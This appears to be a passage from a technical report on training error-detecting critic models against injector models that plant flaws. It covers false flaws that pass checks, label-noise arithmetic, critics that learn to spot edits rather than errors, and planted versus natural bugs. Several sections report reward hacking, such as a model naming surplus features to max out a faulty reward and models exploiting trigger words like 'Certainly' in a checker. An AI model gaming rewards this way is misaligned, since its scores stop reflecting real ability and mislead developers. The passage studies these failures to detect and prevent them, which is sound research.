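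Flaws that pass model filters still need a human audit. In *Tampered ML*, validators with graduate-level training judged a sample of the flaws that several model filters had approved. From that sample, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the flaws are valid (95% confidence interval 81% to 91%), so about one in seven passed every filter despite being invalid.

It is also worth checking a smaller sample of the flaws that the critic caught, because if one of them isn't genuine, the critic earned reward for a false alarm. Some rejected edits need auditing too, to estimate how often the check rejects genuine flaws. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used a similar design to study solutions that reach the right answer by a shortcut. These were too rare for a simple random sample, so the team used a model's verdicts to select both suspicious and clean solutions, and experts labelled them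 without seeing the verdicts. To estimate an overall rate from such a sample, developers have to weight each group by its true size.

### Disagreement, expertise and cost

The 3% limit assumes that the auditors make no mistakes. In *OpenClawBench* (2026), two people with backgrounds in AI research judged whether 140 runs by AI agents were normal, and agreed on 118 (84.3%). If they were equally reliable and made independent mistakes, each was wrong about 9% of the time. An auditor with that error rate would wrongly reject about nine flaws in a sample of 100 genuine ones.

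Having two people judge every flaw separately reduces such mistakes. They can then discuss the cases on which they differ, as the annotators did in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), but they can reach agreement and still be wrong. If two competent readers disagreed at first, the flaw may be ambiguous, so it is safer to leave it out of the critic's training.

Some flaws take a specialist to judge. Li, Jin and colleagues mention a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which the evaluation group METR needed the contest's maintainer to tell real improvements from brittle ones. Even specialists can miss errors. Nie, Ye and colleagues report that OSVerify found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, after human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed it. An auditor who misses a subtle error will call a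 genuine flaw false, and an injector penalized for that verdict loses reward for some of its best work.

Careful auditing is slow. The annotators in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* each needed 25 to 50 hours to check 20 long research transcripts claim by claim. At that pace, two people who each audited the same 100 transcripts would need 250 to 500 hours in total, and they would have to repeat the audit as the injector changed. Checking only one marked edit per transcript should be much faster, unless the effect of the edit depends on the rest of the work.

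A model can save people time by showing them where to look. For *SearchAuditor* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 marked likely errors in transcripts that averaged about 65,000 tokens (pieces of words), and people then corrected or discarded its suggestions. The team chose a model it was not evaluating. For inserted errors, the model that helps people should likewise differ from the injector and the judge. Its suggestions may sway people just as an explanation may sway a judge, so it would help if people recorded a first verdict on the edit before reading the suggestions or the explanation.

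A validator can also remove some false flaws before people see them. If half of the injector's wins are false, an auditor has to read two wins to find each genuine flaw. A validator that removes 60% of the false flaws and 5% of the genuine ones lowers this to about 1.4. The genuine flaws it removes are probably among the subtlest, so the auditor should also read some of what it removes.

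## What a weak check does to the critic

Every false flaw that passes the check enters the critic's training labeled "flawed". A critic that correctly approves Edit B, the harmless change from `x <= n` to `not x > n`, loses a point, and its next update makes it slightly less likely to approve such programs. The injector's update makes such edits more common, so the next batch contains more mislabeled programs.

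If the critic begins to flag edits like B, the injector no longer wins by writing them, but by then the critic also raises false alarms on correct code.

### When false alarms start to pay

Whether the critic gets that far depends on how much correct work it sees. Suppose a share *m* of its inputs carry the label "flawed", and a share *q* of those look just like correct work, so that nothing in them tells the critic otherwise. These make up *mq* of all inputs, and correct work with the right label makes up 1 − *m*. The critic can't tell the two groups apart, so it has to treat them alike. With rewards of +1 and −1, flagging all of them earns more than approving all of them only if

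*mq* > 1 − *m*.

In an even mix (*m* = 0.5), the critic never gains by flagging work that looks correct, because *q* would have to exceed 1 and can't. It still loses a point on every false flaw it approves, and its accuracy against the labels can't rise above 1 − *q*/2. If 80% of the inputs are labelled "flawed", the critic gains by flagging work that looks correct once *q* exceeds 0.25.

| Share of labelled flaws that look correct (*q*) | Score for approving them, even mix | Score for approving them, 80% labelled flawed |
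|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.5% | 96% |
| 10% | 95% | 92% |
| 25% | 87.5% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 60% |

A critic that flags everything scores 50% in the even mix and 80% in the other, so the threshold in the last column is 25%.

Genuine flaws that are too subtle for the critic also count towards *q*, since it can't tell them from correct work either. The critic may learn to detect those flaws, but it can't learn to detect an error in Edit B. A developer could raise the penalty for a false alarm from one point to two, which would raise the threshold for *q* by half, but the critic would then also flag fewer of the genuine errors it is unsure of.

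The Hide and Seek Game does not fix the share of correct solutions in the critic's training data. For each problem, the injector writes eight solutions, and Zou and colleagues train the critic only on the one with the highest injector reward. A solution that matches the reference answer gets a reward of at most 0.05, so the critic trains on one only when all eight match. As the injector improves, nearly all of the critic's training solutions are labeled "flawed". At *m* = 0.95, false alarms start to increase the critic's reward when *q* is only about 5%.

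Picking the attempt with the highest reward also favours false flaws. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of being a false flaw that passes the check, and the critic catches every genuine flaw but approves the false ones. With eight attempts per problem, a false flaw then gets the highest reward on about 34% of problems (1 − 0.95^8).

### Inverted labels and lenient tests

Critics in an even mix should tolerate a fair number of wrong labels, and some experimental evidence supports this. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on the MBPP exercises and sometimes inverted the test results for a whole group of attempts at one exercise. A false flaw similarly inverts a critic's scoring, because every right verdict on that input loses a point and every wrong one gains one.

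If a group's results are inverted with probability *p*, the average update is 1 − 2*p* times the clean one, before applying a safeguard that limits the size of updates. If *p* is below one half, the update is weaker but still points in the right direction. Among inputs that look correct to a critic, *p* is *mq*/(*mq* + 1 − *m*), which is below one half exactly when *mq* is below 1 − *m*.

The average score of an 8-billion-parameter model stayed within one percentage point of the clean result at inversion rates up to 20%, although the uncertainty allows a loss of almost three points at 20%. The score stayed within about two points at 30% and fell substantially at 40%. For a critic trained on an even mix, a 20% inversion rate corresponds to *q* = 25%, and a 40% rate to *q* = 67%.

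But Plesner and colleagues redrew the inversions each time an exercise came up, and they note that this doesn't model a checker with lasting blind spots. An injector's false flaws come from those blind spots, so the same kinds of correct work repeatedly get the wrong label.

The errors in Zhang's study of leaky MBPP tests were lasting but did little harm. Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the lenient tests than with the stricter ones, but ability on new exercises was almost the same. However, lenient tests reward right programs as well as wrong ones, so the update often favors neither. Every passing program failed the larger test set in only 12% to 14% of the groups that had a passing program. A false flaw always rewards the critic's wrong verdict and penalizes the right one, so Zhang's result is weak evidence that false flaws do little harm to critics.

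### Faulty rewards measured against the truth

Most experiments can't show how much a faulty reward differs from the true score on each answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute the true score. In this task, a model explains why an access rule allowed or blocked a request by naming the features that mattered. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out every smallest set of features that settles a decision.

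The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with different rewards and also scored every answer with the exact reward. The model started at 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

| Reward used in training | True score at the end |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Checks that the named features settle the decision, but ignores surplus ones | 0.667 and 0.639 |
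| Checks only that the decision is stated correctly | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature at random 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Works from an outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |

In the second row, the model learned to name nearly every feature. Its score under the faulty reward reached 0.940 in the first run, while its true score fell. In the third row, almost every answer earned full reward, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. The outdated policy often gave the wrong score but seldom ranked a worse answer above a better one, and it did no visible harm.

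The best predictor of damage was how often a reward scored the worse of two answers higher, multiplied by the share of steps that taught the model anything. At the same value of this product, rewards that overrated answers did more than twice as much damage as rewards that underrated them. The size of the damage didn't replicate. The damage from ignoring surplus features was 0.218 in the original setup but only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten runs on other hardware and software, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain the difference.

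By this standard, false flaws are a harmful kind of error, because their labels rank the wrong verdict above the right one. If half of the critic's inputs are labelled as flawed and one in five of those labels is false, this happens on 10% of its inputs.

### Learning to spot edits

The false flaws described so far look just like correct work, but many others don't. For example, programmers rarely write `not x > n`. Suppose a critic trains on 1,000 programs, half of them labelled "flawed". Fifty of the programs labelled "flawed" are harmless rewrites that use this expression, and only five of the correct programs use it. About 91% of the programs containing the expression are then labelled "flawed", so the critic scores better in training by flagging it, even though only half of all the programs have that label. The critic will later raise a false alarm whenever a programmer uses the expression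 in correct code.

The critic can learn to detect edits instead of errors, even when the check is perfect. In SPC, the correct steps come from the models that solved the problems, while a separately trained injector writes the flawed ones, so the critic could tell them apart by style. It also improved on human-labelled benchmarks, where no injector had edited the steps, which suggests that it learned more than differences in style.

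False flaws favour a critic that takes the shortcut of spotting edits instead of finding errors. If all labelled flaws are genuine, a critic that finds every error and a critic that spots every edit both score 100%. If one in five labelled flaws is false, the critic that finds errors drops to 90% on an even mix of edited and unedited samples, while the one that spots edits still scores 100%.

Adding harmless edits labeled "correct", as Pahwa and colleagues do, removes much of this advantage, but only if the check recognizes most harmless edits as harmless. If a batch contains 100 harmless rewrites and the check certifies 60 of them as errors, the critic still does better by flagging them all.

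Spotting edits would probably stall a critic's progress before reversing it. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depends on whether a wrongly rewarded habit tends to accompany right or wrong answers. When their checker accepted any answer that contained "Certainly", the models opened with that word and mostly went on to reason correctly. Their performance levelled off below what models reached with an accurate checker, but it didn't collapse as it did with "python". In tests with many other trigger phrases, common ones that tended to accompany wrong answers led to collapse, and those that accompanied right answers led to a plateau. Spotting edits resembles "Certainly" at first, because edits accompany genuine errors as long as most inserted flaws are real, but it would come to resemble "python" if most were false.

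### Genuine bugs that no longer look natural

A check can also work as designed and still leave the critic with poor training material. Choi and colleagues' July 2026 work on Anchored Self-Play shows this for a solver. A 7-billion-parameter model inserted bugs into correct programs and, as the solver, repaired them. A bug counted as valid if the program ran and failed at least one test, and the reward for inserting it was highest when the solver repaired it in some attempts but not all.

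Choi and colleagues then tested repairs on 127 new tasks, each with four faulty programs. For one, a person inserted a bug into a correct solution. For another, a person edited a model's failed solution. The other two were unedited failed solutions from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and gpt-oss-20b.

The untrained model repaired 25.8% of the programs on average, and plain self-play raised this to 29.1%. But during training, the solver's early gains later shrank on the two kinds of program that people had worked on. The injector kept producing bugs that failed the tests, but they looked less and less like bugs that people or models make on their own. The tests can't prevent this because they check only whether a program fails, not whether anyone would plausibly write it.

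The repair uses 900 reference bugs from the same four sources, taken from the training tasks, in two ways:

- *Similarity reward*: A separate model turns each edit into a list of numbers, so that similar edits get similar lists. The system measures how close the injector's edit is to the nearest reference bugs and subtracts the injector's recent average. An edit that is more realistic than usual earns a bonus, and a less realistic one loses reward. The system limits the size of this adjustment and applies it only to valid bugs.
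- *Reference mixing*: Some of the time, the solver gets a reference bug in place of the injector's bug. Only the solver learns from these rounds, since the injector didn't write the bug.

Mixing alone gave an average of 29.5% and the similarity reward alone 30.9%, but together they reached 36.1%. Even 50 reference bugs helped.

| Share of programs repaired | Bug inserted by a person | Model failure edited by a person | Failure by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Failure by gpt-oss-20b |
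|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 63.7% | 31.5% | 8.7% | 12.6% |
| With reference bugs | 65.0% | 37.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% |

Most of the gain came from the models' own failures. The difference in the first column is about two programs. When the references all came from people, the solver repaired 67.5% of the human-inserted bugs but only 11.0% of gpt-oss-20b's failures. A developer therefore needs examples of the errors the finished critic should catch. The test in this experiment used the same four sources as the references.

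The similarity reward can't replace the validity check. Edit B changes one comparison, as many real bugs do, so it might well earn the bonus if it passed the check.

### Catching planted errors but not natural ones

An error can be realistic and still teach a model little about its own mistakes. In a December 2025 experiment on self-correction, Wu and colleagues trained three small models on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. One solution in five contained one to four planted errors. Each error was followed by a sentence admitting the mistake and then the correct step. The models learned to produce the admission and the correction, but not the error.

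To test the models, researchers stopped a solution right after its first error and let the model continue. Some errors were planted, and others were natural errors made by a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 noticed 94% of the planted errors but 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, gemma-3 noticed 83% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones. Qwen2.5 noticed more of the natural errors on multiplication, 78%, but it corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the planted ones. In a quarter of cases it repeated the mistake.

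This gap probably comes from where the errors occur. The injector chose places at random, whereas a model goes wrong at points where the context makes the wrong step seem right. Poor coverage can't explain the gap, because when the team drew 10,000 planted errors for each of 100 natural multiplication errors, more than 95% of the natural errors appeared word for word. A perfect validity check would not have closed the gap either, because the correct step was known and all the planted errors were genuine. Reinforcement learning against an adapting injector might transfer better.

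Inserted errors can also be easier to repair because the rest of the work is still right. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 repaired 67.7% of the human-inserted bugs but only 17.3% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on the same tasks when it saw no test output. With test output, it repaired 50.4% of those failures, so some of them may have depended on requirements that only the tests made clear.

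In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) found a similar gap in reviewing. Twelve models judged descriptions of computer hardware without running them. On the same 42 designs, they missed 28 of 504 real bugs written by language models (5.6%), but only 9 of 504 bugs made by changing a single operator or value (1.8%). Each design kept the same specification and correct version, so the gap reflects the bugs themselves.

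Older bug detectors showed the same weakness. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) reports that detectors trained on inserted bugs were over 90% accurate on inserted bugs, but that fewer than 10% of their warnings about real software were right. Much of that could be because bugs are rare in real software. If one function in a hundred has a bug, a detector that correctly classifies 90% of buggy functions and 90% of bug-free ones will still be wrong in about 92% of its warnings. But a second phase of training on real bugs improved the detectors considerably, so the inserted bugs were probably part of the problem.

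In *DeepMutants* (2021), a little extra training on synthetic bugs raised a detector's score on synthetic variable-misuse bugs by nearly 37% but reduced its ability to locate real ones by about 8%. A developer who measured only the synthetic score would have concluded that the detector had improved.

### Bad labels or a weak opponent

A critic's score can drop for reasons other than its labels. SPC's score on ProcessBench fell from 76.8% to 72.0% when the second round used one-sided games against the newest critic, but rose to 77.7% when the same injector faced the older critic. Chen and colleagues suggest that overfitting may have caused the drop, and that the critic may learn little from one-sided games.

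Both attempts used the same injector and the same validity check, so about the same share of the accepted edits should have been false flaws. A mismatched opponent is therefore the better explanation, although false flaws could have contributed. The critic judges each altered step four times, and training works best on steps where it was both right and wrong at least once. A strong critic is often right all four times about a genuine flaw, which removes that flaw from the usable data.

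Suppose 5% of accepted edits are false, and each critic flags them as often as it flags correct steps in PRM800K, which is 32% of the time for the older critic and 41% for the newer one. If every genuine flaw is equally hard to catch, false flaws make up about 5% of the usable steps with the older critic and 9% with the newer one. A weak check can therefore do more harm when the opponents are mismatched.

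Separate scores for correct and flawed steps would help tell the causes apart. After SPC's first round, the share of correct PRM800K steps that the critic accepted fell from 67.8% to 59.4%, while the share of errors it caught rose from 74.2% to 86.1%. Training on false flaws would produce this pattern. But on DeltaBench, which contains longer solutions by reasoning models, the share of correct steps accepted rose from 45.9% to 68.4%, and the share of errors caught fell from 64.0% to 49.3%. A general habit of flagging correct work should have appeared on both benchmarks. Chen and colleagues don't give these separate scores for the critic whose score fell to 72.0%.

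### Measurements that would reveal the damage early

The training reward is a poor warning sign because it uses the same labels that the false flaws have corrupted. In one of Arunkumar and colleagues' replication runs, the faulty reward stayed near its maximum while the model ended 0.094 below the one trained on the exact reward. Developers need to test the critic throughout training on a fixed set of items that neither the injector nor the check helped make.

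| What the fixed test set shows | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The critic flags more and more correct work that nobody edited | False flaws that look like correct work |
| It flags harmless edits much more often than untouched work | It has learned to spot edits |
| It catches more inserted errors but no more natural ones | The injector's flaws have become unrealistic |
| It catches nearly all of the injector's genuine flaws and stops improving | The injector is too weak an opponent |

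The first two rows require a test set that includes correct work, which is easy to leave out when the aim is to catch errors. In the hardware benchmark, GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the faulty designs but rejected 58.8% of the correct ones, so it would have looked nearly perfect on a test with only faulty designs.

The test set doesn't have to be large. With 400 correct items, a rise in false alarms from 5% to 10% is about 2.7 standard errors, which is hard to mistake for chance. With 100 items, the same rise is only about 1.3 standard errors, and a developer could easily dismiss it as chance.

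Checking whether the critic names the right error also helps. Mahmud found that Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but gave the real reason for only 41%. If the share of correct reasons falls while the detection rate holds steady, the critic is probably reacting to something other than the error.

A stricter second check can find false flaws among the labels, but it is also sometimes wrong. In 2,821 of Zhang's cases, a program passed the original tests but failed the larger set. In an audit with written rules, 69% of these were at first judged genuinely wrong, but that share fell to 48% as the team identified faulty tests and unclear conventions.

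The critic's misses are the best place to begin such an audit, especially those it shares with other models. Six of the 120 faulty designs in Mahmud's original benchmark turned out to be equivalent to the correct versions and failed only because of how the simulator handled timing. Those six accounted for 59 of the twelve models' 118 apparent misses. Three of them came from one bug generator and made it look unusually deceptive, because most models appeared to miss 30% to 50% of its bugs. Once Mahmud removed those three, nine of the twelve models missed none of the generator's bugs.
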